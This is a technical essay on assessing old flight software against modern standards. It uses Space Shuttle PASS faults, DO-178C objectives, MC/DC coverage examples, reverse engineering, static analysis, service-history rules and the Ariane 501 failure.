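On the launch pad, nearly every task ran one cycle late, but the task that collected commands from the ground ran on time and was therefore early relative to the others. Rockwell had designed the backup to ignore any bus that carried data at an unexpected time, because this could mean PASS was failing, so the backup ignored half of the critical buses.

Garman doubted that any analysis tool of the day could have connected a delay in a bus routine with the timing of telemetry. Testing might have revealed the connection, but most simulations resumed from a saved state, which skipped the start-up, and simulated telemetry equipment was too inaccurate to reproduce the timing. The same fault had apparently occurred in a laboratory about four months earlier. Nobody pursued it, probably because a problem that disappears on the second attempt looks like a quirk of the test equipment.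 An assessor who finds an unexplained, unrepeated anomaly in an old test log should treat it as a possible software fault.

NASA cleared the problem by switching the computers off and on again, and launched on 12 April. The avionics laboratory later spent eight hours restarting computers to reproduce the fault, and succeeded on the 75th run. Garman did not consider the fault dangerous in flight, because it could occur only at start-up and the crew would have known that the backup was not working.

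### Four faults that flew

Orr's slides describe more dangerous faults, the ones that could have killed a crew. For each he lists the flights that carried it and gives rough odds for the conditions that would have triggered it. These are four of them:

| Report | Flights listed | Odds of the triggering conditions | Could the backup have taken over? | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25365R | 1 | Less than 1 in 240 | Yes | September 1981 |
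| 63507 | 24 | Less than 1 in 240 | No | March 1986 |
| 54961 | 14 | About 1 in 1,000 | Yes | April 1986 |
| 100329 | 24 | About 1 in 100,000 | Only if the crew noticed in time | April 1988 |

The lists of 24 flights leave out the seventh mission, STS-7. This is probably an oversight, since both faults were in the code before the first flight.

**25365R.** In September 1981 a fuel spill delayed the second Shuttle flight, and its crew went back to Houston for more training. They were practising an emergency landing at Rota, Spain, with all three main engines out, when all four PASS computers froze. The crew switched to the backup, which worked.

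The fault was in code that connected the propellant tanks of the orbital manoeuvring engines to the smaller jets that steered the vehicle. This job took several passes through the code, and a variable kept track of which step came next. If PASS detected the third engine failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second, it restarted the job before the first attempt had finished, without resetting the variable, which then pointed to a step that did not exist. The computers jumped into unrelated code, corrupted the operating system's own status word, and from then on only recorded the same overflow every 345 microseconds. The emergency was already very unlikely, and nobody had tested a third failure in that half-second window.

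When a fault escaped, IBM's rule was to remove it, find its root cause, correct the weakness in the process that had let it through, and search the rest of the software for similar faults. In this case, Clemons noticed that three or four earlier, milder faults had the same pattern, in which something interrupted a job of several passes and the job restarted incorrectly. He gave the reports to three recent graduates, who took a week and a half to write seven questions that a reviewer could ask about any such job. Orr lists questions of this kind, such as what the code does if the job restarts before it is complete, or if data that should stay constant changes partway through.

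IBM tried the questions on a few modules, some of which had known faults. The reviewers found all the known faults and raised some false alarms. Then everyone in the organisation applied the questions to the whole of PASS. They found about 35 suspected faults, of which 17 were real and one was serious. After an interrupted countdown, the serious fault could have let the Shuttle lift off without the safety checks on its solid rocket boosters.

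**Fault 63507** was in the same propellant code, and the 1981 search should have found it. PASS opened and closed the valves in one order for an abort in which the Shuttle could still reach a runway, and in another order for more severe cases. If a second engine failed during the first 1.5 seconds of the sequence, PASS switched orders partway through. The steering jets could then fire with no propellant, fail, and leave the crew unable to control roll on the one remaining engine. If the crew had switched to the backup, the jets would still have had no propellant.

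In 1981, five years before the fault was discovered, a reviewer using the seven questions had apparently looked at the variable responsible and decided that it was harmless. The requirements for changing from one kind of abort to another were unclear, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the dangerous sequence was impossible. Tests had not included that timing, and crews rarely practised such aborts. Orr gives two accounts of the discovery, crediting verification testing in his summary and a review of code for the Shuttle's new computers in his more detailed description.

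**54961.** Crews could reset parts of an actuator by typing a two-digit number, with a first digit from 1 to 6 and a second from 1 to 4. If they typed anything else, PASS was supposed to display an error message and stop. It displayed the message but then used the invalid number to calculate where in memory to write. This could overwrite tables the operating system needed, including the return addresses of routines.

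The programmer had left out a pair of statements, DO and END, that should have grouped a block of code under one condition. The design chart included both statements. Reviewers missed the omission, perhaps because the block was two and a half pages long and full of other DO and END pairs.

Unit testing missed the fault too, although the tests had executed the faulty code and exercised every decision both ways. The damage occurred outside the module, and the testers had recorded only what happened inside it. Later verification tests entered both legal and illegal numbers and checked the display message and the actuator's state, which were correct. IBM's developers eventually noticed the fault while working on a change for the new computers. Orr thinks the chance of an accident was probably zero, because crews hardly ever used this function during ascent or entry. The fault is still a strong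 warning about coverage figures, which show whether a test reached the code but not whether anyone checked the right part of memory.

**100329.** If a main engine failed during ascent, PASS was supposed to call a task that raised the power of the other two. It detected failures using a stored count of the engines that had previously been working, but a programmer had initially set this count to 0 instead of 3. If an engine had failed within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition, PASS would not have raised the power of the other two, and the resulting trajectory could have overheated or overstressed the vehicle.

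The requirements did not mention the stored count, so testers working from them would have had no reason to check it. IBM had had standards for initial values since before the first flight, but this fault was missed. A tester would have seen it only by failing an engine within a single 40-millisecond period. McDonnell Douglas, working for NASA, found the fault by reading the code.

### How many escaped

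Before the first flight, IBM issued 16 major releases of PASS for testing and training, and staff confirmed 2,764 discrepancy reports as genuine errors. Nobody graded them by severity at the time. Orr estimates the number that could have caused the loss of a crew from a later analysis, which found that about 1 in 50 errors in the ascent and entry software were that serious:

2,764 ÷ 50 ≈ 55.

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the 2,764 were unrelated to ascent or entry, which would make 55 too high, but Orr also suspects that dangerous errors were more common in the early releases.

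By January 1986, when Challenger was lost for reasons unrelated to software, PASS had flown 25 times. It still contained over 300 latent faults that people would find during the next 25 years. While flights were suspended until September 1988, teams reviewed the code again using what they had learned from earlier faults, and tested more of the abort cases. They found five faults of the loss-of-crew class that had already flown, including the last three described above.

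Orr lists no fault of this class that flew on or after STS-26, the first flight after the accident. Zelkowitz and Rus count one, in dormant code that never ran. The sources also disagree about earlier totals. The 1993 review reports that eight of the most serious errors were in code used in flight, while Zelkowitz and Rus count nine before 1988. They disagree about individual faults too. The review states that the Shuttle flew with the fault in report 51057, in which PASS sent guidance values to the backup in the wrong order, but Orr records that simulator staff caught it before flight. Some of the differences probably come from how each source treated dormant code. None of the sources reports that any of these faults caused a failure in flight.

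NASA's estimate of the risk also fell. NASA later used a risk model to estimate a 1 in 600 chance that, during the first flight's ascent, a software error would cause a catastrophe and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew. By STS-133 in 2011, the estimated chance of a catastrophic software error during ascent was 1 in 4,400, about seven times lower. The improvement may be larger, because the first figure excludes catastrophes the crew would have survived by ejecting, and the later Shuttle had no ejection seats. Both figures are model estimates, however, and 135 flights without a disaster caused by software are too few to confirm a risk as low as 1 in 4,400.

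### The "zero defect" reputation

By the end of the programme, the software was famous for being nearly perfect. SLDinfo reported that only three software errors had appeared in flight in 12 years, and that the last error to need a correction in orbit had occurred 24 years earlier. *The Legacy of Space Shuttle Flight Software* (2011), by Orr and three colleagues, claims that the software had one of the lowest defect rates in the industry.

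This record mostly describes failures, so the software could still have been full of latent faults. STS-52 flew in 1992 with 50 waivers for PASS, each a decision to fly with a known problem. Three of the waivers covered faults that could in theory have destroyed the Shuttle, but only if the crew departed from procedure or more equipment failed than the design allowed for. The 1993 review also reports 12 less serious errors that appeared in flight between 1981 and the review, three of which threatened the mission.

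Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, is often quoted in support of the software's reputation. He admired the software team, particularly the verification group's adversarial approach, and thought the team's attitude was far better than the one that had gradually lowered standards for the boosters and main engines. But he was judging the process, and in 1986, the year he published that opinion, engineers found that four faults capable of killing a crew had already flown. Feynman also opposed managers' suggestions that NASA could save money by cutting tests so late in the programme, and wanted them to ask for fewer changes instead.

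The National Research Council's committee was more critical, although it thought the process generally good. Its main complaint was that IBM and Rockwell paid little attention to unusual situations, such as several failures at once or a mistake by the crew. Herbert Hecht had estimated in an earlier study for NASA that better handling of rare conditions could have avoided more than two-thirds of the most severe failures found in late testing. The committee also noted that inspectors compared each module with its requirements without asking whether the requirements were right, and that nobody analysed PASS, the backup and the hardware together as one system. Intermetrics had reported four severe problems between PASS and the backup, including one that could have shut down all the main engines.

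In 1992, while Endeavour was chasing an Intelsat satellite, the calculation that should have guided the rendezvous did not reach an answer because it mixed numbers of different precision. IBM had coded the software properly and it had passed every test, but the requirements themselves specified the mixture. Intermetrics had already found more than 3,400 places in PASS where a program assigned a number of one precision to a variable of another. To save money, NASA restricted the detailed study to safety-critical functions, which did not include the rendezvous calculation. The committee thought that Intermetrics might well have found the fault if NASA had let it continue.

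The committee concluded that reviewers needed funding and managers from outside the Shuttle programme. Zelkowitz and Rus, who studied the years up to 1999, describe a contractor that chose its own priorities and had a separate route for reporting to NASA. The arrangement may have improved because NASA moved its management to another facility in 1997, but the Shuttle budget still funded it. In 1992 NASA had cut the number of functions under review from 15 to six. Anyone relying on an old "independent" review should find out which parts of the software the reviewers were allowed to examine.

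Leveson, who led the 1993 committee, rejects claims that the Shuttle's software had "zero defects" or was "bug free", but she considers it better than most software written today. She attributes most of the errors to periods when the team relaxed its own rules or morale was low. Orr and Daryl Peltier make a similar point in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* (2010), describing trouble with morale and staffing between 1993 and 1998, as the aerospace industry consolidated. A documented process may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of a particular release, and it can be worth checking the release date against the team's history.

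### Reading the code and running it

Orr classifies 17 errors of the highest severity that escaped into released versions of PASS after 1981. Running the software revealed ten of them, and analysing it without running it revealed the other seven. The PASS team found ten of the 17, McDonnell Douglas found one, and the rest were found at the crew simulator (four) and the avionics laboratory (two). Seven of the 17 errors had never flown.

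The ten and the seven are faults that had already got past inspection, unit tests and often much else, so they are little guide to the thousands that earlier checks removed, and they don't show that testing works better. They do show that each method catches faults the other misses. Reading the code suits faults that depend on a very small window of time, because a reader can see a wrong initial value without recreating the emergency in which it would matter. Running the software is better at exposing combinations that nobody has thought of, and is necessary where the hardware may not behave as documented. In 1984, for example, engineers expected a device that fired the Shuttle's separation charges to tolerate a certain delay between commands from PASS, and only a hurried hardware test before a launch showed that it would not.

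Simulators could not always reproduce a fault. One fault found in 1986 mixed ascent and entry software during a particular kind of abort. IBM tried to reproduce it realistically and failed, because the simulated Shuttle went out of control before the fault would have appeared. The aerodynamic models were poor for that kind of flight, and the simulation had no pilot in the loop. When testers of old software report that they could not reproduce a fault, it matters whether their simulation could reach the point where the fault would appear.

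It is harder to say which of the checks made the Shuttle safer after 1988, because their effects cannot be separated in the error counts. Zelkowitz and Rus give much of the credit to the outside review, noting that nine of the most serious errors flew before it began and only one afterwards. But the review began just after two years of intensive searching, when many of the old faults had already gone. Inspections had also become stricter, and once the fleet had new computers in 1991, IBM could run up to six tests with three computers at once, instead of one.

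The four faults suggest that someone with old code and a limited budget should begin by carefully reading code that takes several passes to finish a job, handles values missing from the requirements, or runs only in emergencies. Where the requirements are too vague to show whether a dangerous sequence is possible, someone who understands the vehicle has to decide, because a code reviewer may wrongly dismiss the sequence as impossible. New tests should record changes to memory outside the module as well as its expected outputs.

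## Comparing old verification records with today's requirements

Apollo and Shuttle engineers did much of what DO-178C now requires, though they used other names for it and kept different records. In a gap analysis, an assessor compares the old records with the modern objectives and notes where evidence is missing. This shows which questions nobody answered at the time and which of those can still be answered.

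### What DO-178C requires at Level A

Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives at Level A in DO-178C, compared with the 66 that Ferrell and Ferrell's *Software Service History Handbook* (2002) gives for DO-178B. The increase is less significant than it looks. Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the committee set out to revise the standard "without raising the bar", and some of the new objectives were already in DO-178B's text but not in its tables. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists ten tables for DO-178C, and five of them concern verification.

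Most of the technical objectives depend on a chain of documents. Developers turn the system's needs into high-level requirements, refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code and tests that address it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Tests are based on the requirements. Some use normal inputs, while robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as an impossible sensor reading, so the requirements must also specify what the software should do when its inputs are wrong. Many Level A objectives also require independence, meaning that the person who checks an item cannot be the person who produced it.

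The middle column below is based on Apollo and the Shuttle. Programmes with poorer archives will have less.

| Level A requirement | What a programme from the 1960s to the 1980s typically has | What engineers can rebuild now |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable requirements | Detailed specifications with gaps on timing, memory and initial values, and few links to individual tests | Most links; missing requirements only with help from people who understand the vehicle |
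| Requirements-based tests | Many test plans and results | Any test, if the code can still run |
| Robustness tests | Selected failures, but few combinations of them | New tests of abnormal cases |
| Structural coverage | Paths marked by hand on charts, or decision coverage of changed code in the best 1980s programmes | A full measurement, by rerunning the tests on an emulator |
| Independence | A separate test group or outside contractor, sometimes for only part of the software | A new independent review |
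| Worst-case timing and stack use | Measurements from simulator runs | Calculations from known instruction times, checked on hardware |
| Match between source and executable code | Program listings, and sometimes a surviving compiler | A comparison of the listing with an image of the memory |
| Control of data loaded separately | Lists of constants for each flight | A check of surviving values against requirements |
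| Configuration control | Change forms and release names | The identity of a surviving version, but not a lost history of changes |

Verification records for civil equipment from the 1980s also have gaps. The FAA's guidance on legacy systems (2003) points out that DO-178A required tests to exercise the software's logic and computations but did not say how thoroughly. Neither DO-178A nor the original DO-178 dealt with tool qualification. An approval file from that time may therefore contain a complete set of passed tests but no coverage figure, and some of its results may come from tools that nobody evaluated. The FAA does not treat such an approval as void, and when someone changes the software, the unaffected parts can keep their original approval.

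### Statement, decision and modified condition/decision coverage

The aviation industry agreed to use coverage to decide when testing can stop, according to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. The coverage required depends on the software level. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines the three coverage measures that DO-178B introduced and DO-178C kept.

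Levels A, B and C require statement coverage, which means that the tests execute every statement at least once. Levels A and B also require decision coverage, which means that every decision comes out both true and false. A decision is a true-or-false expression, such as the one that controls an "if" statement, and its smallest true-or-false parts are called conditions. Only Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Each condition must take both values, and the tests must show that it can change the decision's outcome while the other conditions stay fixed.

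Suppose that an aircraft should raise its ground spoilers if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the left wheel (B) or the right wheel (C) has touched down. The decision is:

A and (B or C).

Decision coverage takes two tests. In both, the left wheel is down and the right wheel is not. The spoilers are armed in the first test and unarmed in the second, so the decision comes out true and then false, as it should. But the results would have been the same if the programmer had forgotten the wheels and written only "A", the condition that the spoilers are armed.

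Testing every combination of three conditions takes 2³ = 8 tests, but 20 conditions would take 1,048,576. MC/DC generally needs only one more test than the number of conditions, so four tests are enough here and 21 would be enough for 20 conditions. Hayhurst and Veerhusen give the first four tests in this table for the same expression in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. The last column shows the results if the programmer misplaced the brackets.

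| Test | A | B | C | Correct: A and (B or C) | Wrong: (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True | True |
| 2 | True | False | False | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | True | True | True |
| 4 | False | True | False | False | False |
| Alternative to 4 | False | False | True | False | **True** |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A, and their outcomes differ, so A independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 2 show the same for B, and tests 2 and 3 for C. The four tests achieve full MC/DC, yet the wrong program passes all of them. If the right wheel's sensor failed in flight and reported a touchdown, that program could raise the spoilers even though nobody had armed them.

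Replacing test 4 with the alternative in the last row also achieves full MC/DC, because the alternative and test 3 differ only in A. This set does catch the misplaced brackets. Two teams could therefore both report 100% coverage when only one had found the fault.

A program that used an exclusive "or", which is true if exactly one wheel is down, would also pass the original four tests. Only a test with the spoilers armed and both wheels down would expose the error. The tests can also miss a wrong variable if they give it the same values as the right one. Even testing all eight combinations would miss some faults. If the software counts a wheel as "down" at the wrong speed, or if the requirement should have included a fourth condition, the logic is still correct for A, B and C as written. Coverage also doesn't reveal damage elsewhere in memory, as with Shuttle fault 54961.

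### Whether the modern objectives add assurance

Many developers have doubted that MC/DC is worth its cost. In a 1999 industry survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, more than 75% of respondents found the requirement difficult to meet, and 74% called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Sceptics can also argue that good programmes already had the assurance and that modern objectives mainly add documentation. The Shuttle programme supports this argument, since IBM had separate verifiers and required decision coverage for changed code years before DO-178B.

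The best public evidence against the sceptics is in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000). Dupuy and Leveson tested about 6,000 lines of C that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small science satellite. They first tested the software against its specification, then measured coverage and wrote more tests to reach MC/DC.

Much of the code that the first tests had missed was for handling errors. One new test simulated a bad magnetometer reading, and the routine meant to handle it crashed the program. The coverage work also exposed a fault in how the software recorded the state of the solar paddles. An early version had used 1 to mean "deployed". Programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so the value for "all deployed" became 15, but several places in the code still checked for 1. The software would therefore have used the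 inertia figures for closed paddles when they were open. The first tests had missed this because the effect on the satellite's motion was small.

Coverage analysis and the extra tests took about 40% of total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson conclude that a lower level of coverage would not have been enough, but their results support measuring coverage at all more strongly than they support choosing the strictest measure. Only 11% of the decisions combined several conditions, and for the rest MC/DC is the same as decision coverage. Decision coverage would also have exposed the paddle fault, and the problem that only MC/DC revealed was harmless. NASA nevertheless now requires 100% MC/DC for its safety-critical software.

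Each view is right about some objectives. An objective adds assurance if meeting it requires a new test, as on HETE-2. If engineers can meet it by tabulating the links between old requirements and old tests, the software is no safer than before, though the table may be valuable once everyone who remembered those links has retired. Even statement coverage might reveal routines in the Apollo code that no surviving test had reached, because the marked charts measured coverage of the specification rather than of the code. Raising the Shuttle's well-tested code from decision coverage to MC/DC would probably reveal less.

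### Recovering requirements from code

If the requirements are missing, engineers can work backwards from the code. DO-178C allows this reverse engineering when life cycle data never existed, cannot be found or are inadequate, as Rierson explains in *Reverse Engineering*. An engineer reads a routine and writes a low-level requirement describing what it does, then combines these low-level requirements into high-level ones. Other people review the requirements, and testers write tests from them.

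Testing code against requirements derived from that same code is circular, because a fault in the code can become a requirement. Suppose the spoiler code contains the misplaced brackets and nobody has the original specification. An engineer who describes the code accurately will write that the spoilers rise if the pilot has armed them and the left wheel is down, or if the right wheel is down. If testers then derive all eight combinations from this sentence, the program will pass every test despite the fault.

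Shuttle fault 100329 was a wrong starting value for the count of working engines. A specification recovered from that code would have recorded the wrong value as the intended one, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the specification.

DO-178 requires engineers to measure coverage with tests based on requirements, which guards against the related mistake of relying on tests written from the code. Hayhurst and colleagues quote official guidance that such tests are not enough, because they cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented and because testers tend to take the code's actual output as the expected result. An assessor who finds a high coverage figure in an old file should therefore ask how the testers determined the expected results.

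*Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, a report for the FAA by Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016), warns that careless reverse engineering can conceal faults. Its main safeguard is a subject matter expert, who must judge whether the code's behaviour is safe for its intended use and add knowledge of the vehicle that the code does not contain. For Apollo, such an expert could compare the code with the guidance equations, interface documents, crew checklists and flight data. Marking each recovered requirement as either confirmed by an outside source or inferred from the code alone would also help. Tests of an inferred requirement can show whether a later edit has changed the program's behaviour, but not whether the original behaviour was right.

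Verocel, a company that prepares certification evidence, used the method on a library of support routines for the Ada programming language, and the FAA accepted the library for software up to Level A on the Boeing 787. Romanski and Daniels worked for Verocel, so their report is partly an assessment of their own company. The library was also a favourable case for the method, because a published language standard defines what Ada programs must do, whereas the control laws of a particular aircraft may have no such outside reference.

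### Static analysis and formal proof

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Some tools search for patterns that often indicate a fault, such as a variable that the program reads before setting. They can miss faults and raise false alarms. More rigorous tools calculate every value that a variable could take, given stated limits on the inputs, so they can show that no input within those limits will make a number overflow. In a formal proof, engineers state a property mathematically and show that the program has it in every case.

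A proof can cover every combination of input values, which testing cannot do when there are many inputs. Two 16-bit inputs alone have about 4.3 billion combinations. But a proof's conclusion is reliable only if its assumptions are true. An overflow analysis of the code reused on the first Ariane 5 would have found no errors if the engineers had entered Ariane 4's range of speeds.

In one of the best results so far, a tool called Astrée proved in November 2003 that the Airbus A340's primary flight control software, about 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as overflow, division by zero and access outside an array. Patrick Cousot's group in Paris had tailored Astrée to programs that run in a regular cycle and do not allocate memory while running. The proof did not establish that the control laws were right for the aircraft.

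Anomaly rates from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, are less informative than they seem. Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems analysed the aircraft's most critical software in about 1996. An article by Andy German, which Daniels (2014) quotes in *OpenSSL Bug*, reported four anomalies per thousand lines for the best language, SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for analysis, and 500 per thousand for the worst program, which was written in C.

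Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, objects that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification, so these figures do not measure what that verification misses, although some readers took them that way. Daniels led one of the analysis teams and personally examined the worst program, which the approval process rejected. The counts included everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels thinks the data show fewer defects in SPARK than in ordinary Ada, and fewer in Ada than in C, but only one program was written in SPARK.

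*Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes a widely used industrial control system that is a closer match for old flight code. Programmers first wrote it in assembly language and later reverse engineered it into C. A pattern-searching tool reported 2,462 findings, which analysts reduced to 95 that looked significant, then to 13 separate issues, and finally to eight that needed action. Six of the eight were race conditions, faults whose effect depends on the order of two overlapping operations.

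One of them involved a clock that counted milliseconds in 32 bits, on a processor that copied 16 bits at a time. If the lower half of the clock rolled over between the two copies, the program saved a time about 65 seconds in the future. The vulnerable moment lasted 100 nanoseconds and came round every 65.536 seconds, so the chance of hitting it on any one reading was:

100 nanoseconds ÷ 65.536 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹.

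At one reading a second, a single device would fail about once in 21 years, and a plant with 60 devices would have a failure about every four months. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this fault, and any old computer whose clock value has more bits than its memory word could have a similar one. The tool found the fault, but people who understood the system had to separate it from more than 2,000 other reports.

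### Features of old code that help or hinder analysis

Small size helps analysis most. A few people can read all of an Apollo program, but not all of the Shuttle's PASS. Fixed memory also helps, because an analyst does not have to check whether the program will run out of memory by requesting more during flight. Apollo programmers lost part of this advantage by letting unrelated routines share the same words of memory, since an analyst has to work out which routines can be active together. Simple scheduling reduces the number of orders in which events can occur. The Shuttle's backup, with its fixed time slots, should be easier to analyse in this respect than PASS or Apollo's Executive.

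Old processors can make timing easier to calculate. On a modern one, the time an instruction takes can depend on what is already in the cache, a small fast memory. Pothon reports that DO-178C now requires engineers to assess how the compiler, linker and hardware affect worst-case timing, and that the standard recognises code review may not be enough. An addition on the Apollo computer always took two memory cycles, so an analyst can add up the time for each path through a routine. But that sum would not have predicted the 1202 alarms, because it leaves out the radar's false pulses.

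Assembly language simplifies the Level A comparison of source and executable code, because most lines become a single instruction and there is little compiler-generated code to check. It is otherwise hard to analyse. A word of memory may hold an angle, a speed or an address, and it is often unclear from the code which it is, or in what units. Most commercial analysers are designed for C, C++ or Ada, so someone must translate the program or build a model of the old processor, and then show that the translation or model is accurate.

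Other obstacles come from lost tools and knowledge. Without the original assembler or compiler, engineers may be unable to rebuild the program and confirm that the source matches the version that flew. Programmers often didn't write down their timing assumptions. An analyst who sees only the 80-millisecond delay that helped to stop the Shuttle's first countdown cannot tell what depends on it. If the person who chose the delay has retired, talking to them may be more useful than running the analyser again.

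### Which gaps matter most

Few assessors have the resources to fill every gap, so it helps to know how flight software has gone wrong. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, classified 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. Prokop attributed 32 to the code or its logic, nine to stored data, eight to unexpected sensor inputs and six to commands.

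In 22 of the 55 incidents (40%), extra code could have prevented the problem. Usually nobody had anticipated the situation, or the requirements did not cover it. Prokop considered only ten incidents ordinary programming mistakes, and traced none to a compiler, programming language, operating system or development tool. In 85% of cases the software produced wrong output and kept running. Prokop judged that a reboot would have helped in only four incidents, so even thorough restart tests, such as Apollo's, address a small part of the problem.

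These categories depend on judgement, as Prokop acknowledges. For example, the failed synchronisation before the first Shuttle launch is listed as missing code rather than a programming error, although Garman traced it to two code changes. Like Orr's 17 Shuttle errors, the listed faults are also ones that reviews and tests missed. Programming mistakes may be rare among them only because reviews and tests catch most such mistakes. An incident list also cannot show how many disasters a particular check prevented.

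Still, the 40% figure is a strong reason to start with requirements for abnormal situations. Reaching 100% MC/DC would not close this gap, because structural coverage measures only code that exists. Prokop recommends testing under realistic conditions, with real hardware and with inputs outside the normal range. For an old program, that means asking operators and vehicle specialists what could go wrong, checking whether a requirement covers each case, and testing it.

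Data should be checked next, because they are easy to overlook in a code review. On Shuttle flights STS-108 to STS-110, two decades into the programme, a coefficient with the wrong sign made the main engines underperform, which Prokop counts as a significant close call. DO-178C added specific objectives for data files that engineers can change separately from the program, and verification records from the 1970s or 1980s are unlikely to contain an equivalent.

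Measuring coverage could come third, mainly to find error-handling code that no test has run. Comparing source with executable code line by line can usually wait, because Prokop found no incident caused by a compiler. It can't wait if the source may not match the software that flew, because every other check on that source could then be evidence about different software.

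## What years of service can prove

Old flight software often has gaps in its verification records but has been in operation for decades. DO-178B lets an applicant offer this product service history as an alternative way to meet some of its objectives. The history must cover an unbroken period of operation and include a record of successive failures. The FAA commissioned the handbook by Ferrell and Ferrell because applicants had found this simple idea very hard to apply. The handbook is research, not FAA policy, but its worksheets are useful for judging a service record.

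### What makes a record acceptable

Under DO-178B, six matters decide whether a service history is acceptable:

| Matter | What the assessor has to establish |
|---|---|
| Configuration management | Which version ran, where and when |
| Problem reporting | Whether users reported failures, and whether the supplier recorded them all |
| Stability and maturity | Whether the software has settled down or is still changing |
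| Relevance of the environment | How closely the old use matches the proposed one |
| Actual error rate | How the number of errors in the valid period compares with a limit agreed beforehand |
| Effect of modifications | Whether changes to the software or hardware invalidate the earlier hours |

DO-178B sets no minimum number of service hours. A later committee working on ground systems tried to agree on one, with longer periods for more critical software. The attempt failed because the proposals came from software reliability theory, which some people considered immature.

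Even a long service record can replace only part of the usual evidence. About 60% of DO-178B's objectives concern verification, and years of operation resemble several kinds of testing. But a service record provides no direct evidence of how the developers planned the work, wrote the requirements or controlled quality. Ferrell and Ferrell recommend looking for any surviving development records, especially tests of error handling, because normal service exercises that code least. Engineers can also limit the damage from a fault, for example by adding a monitor that checks the software's outputs. But this makes the system more complex, and the handbook warns that service history may not be a practical choice for the most critical systems.

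### Questions to ask about the record

Of the 88 questions in the worksheets, 45 are about problem reporting. This emphasis makes sense, since an unreported failure looks the same as a success. Users who work around a problem may stop reporting it. Suppliers may log a recurring fault only once, or keep faults found in their own laboratories in a separate system. Some programs produce a wrong result without any message, so the user has nothing to report. In most of the incidents Prokop classified, the software kept running with wrong output.

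The assessor also needs to know which version each report concerns. If some operators installed a correction and others did not, their service hours count toward different versions. The timing of reports can also be informative, since a burst of new problems after each release suggests that the supplier checks changes poorly.

For questions about operation, the assessor compares the old job with the new one, including the crew's training, their procedures and the functions they use. In Ferrell and Ferrell's example, 10,000 copies of a program are in use, but only ten do work similar to the proposed job, so only those ten provide relevant hours. If the old job was less critical, the assessor should also reread the old problem reports, since a problem that was a nuisance there may be a hazard in the new job.

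The questions about environment mostly concern the computer, including its processor, memory, timing, numerical precision and recovery from errors. They also cover how much of the good record was due to the software and how much to a fault-tolerant computer that masked the software's errors.

The handbook's example of a changed environment is the Patriot air defence system, which failed to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. Its designers had expected it to run for hours at a time against aircraft. At Dhahran it ran for days to defend against missiles, and a small clock error grew until the system could no longer intercept them. A thousand successful runs of a few hours each would not have revealed this problem.

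### Counting valid hours

Time is the last of the four subjects, and the total that a supplier offers can shrink quickly. Suppose that an airliner has two identical autopilot computers, and that an assessor wants to know about a function that runs only during landing. The figures here are invented:

| What the assessor removes | Hours left |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the running time of both computers) | 24 million |
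| The second computer's hours, because both receive the same inputs | 12 million |
| Hours before the last safety-related correction | 7 million |
| Hours on a different processor | 5 million |
| Hours from operators who did not report problems reliably | 4 million |
| All but the last six minutes of each two-hour flight | 200,000 |

The function has run for less than 1% of the original total. Counting the 2 million landings would be clearer, because that count will still be meaningful if the airline later flies shorter or longer routes. Ferrell and Ferrell likewise allow error rates per landing, per take-off or per operator request.

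Excluding the service hours before a correction is a matter of judgement, because DO-178B does not say when a change should restart the count. Some reliability models restart from zero after a major change, while others are designed to adjust for it. The assessor should choose the rule, the acceptable error rate and the method of calculating that rate before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the rule that makes the software pass.

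### Ariane 501: a good record for a different rocket

Flight 501, the first Ariane 5 flight, carried two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement. They ran practically the same software that was then flying successfully on Ariane 4. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), explains why that success was poor evidence that the software would work on Ariane 5.

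The fault was in a routine for aligning the units before lift-off. Its results were meaningless in flight, but it kept running for about the first 40 seconds. On earlier Arianes, if the countdown stopped between nine and five seconds before zero, this let the launch team resume without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it. The board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

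About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, a value related to horizontal speed became too large for its 16-bit variable. Both units then reported a failure and shut down their processors, as their specification required after any software exception. Shutting down was a reasonable response to a random hardware failure, since the other unit could take over, but both units had the same software and the same inputs. The backup failed a fraction of a second before the active unit. The main computer treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned sharply and broke up.

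During development, engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow and protected four of them, leaving the others unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed the remaining three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so no test of the units used it. Simulations of the whole flight used it, but with software models in place of the real units. Lions reports that a ground test with simulated accelerations would have exposed the fault.

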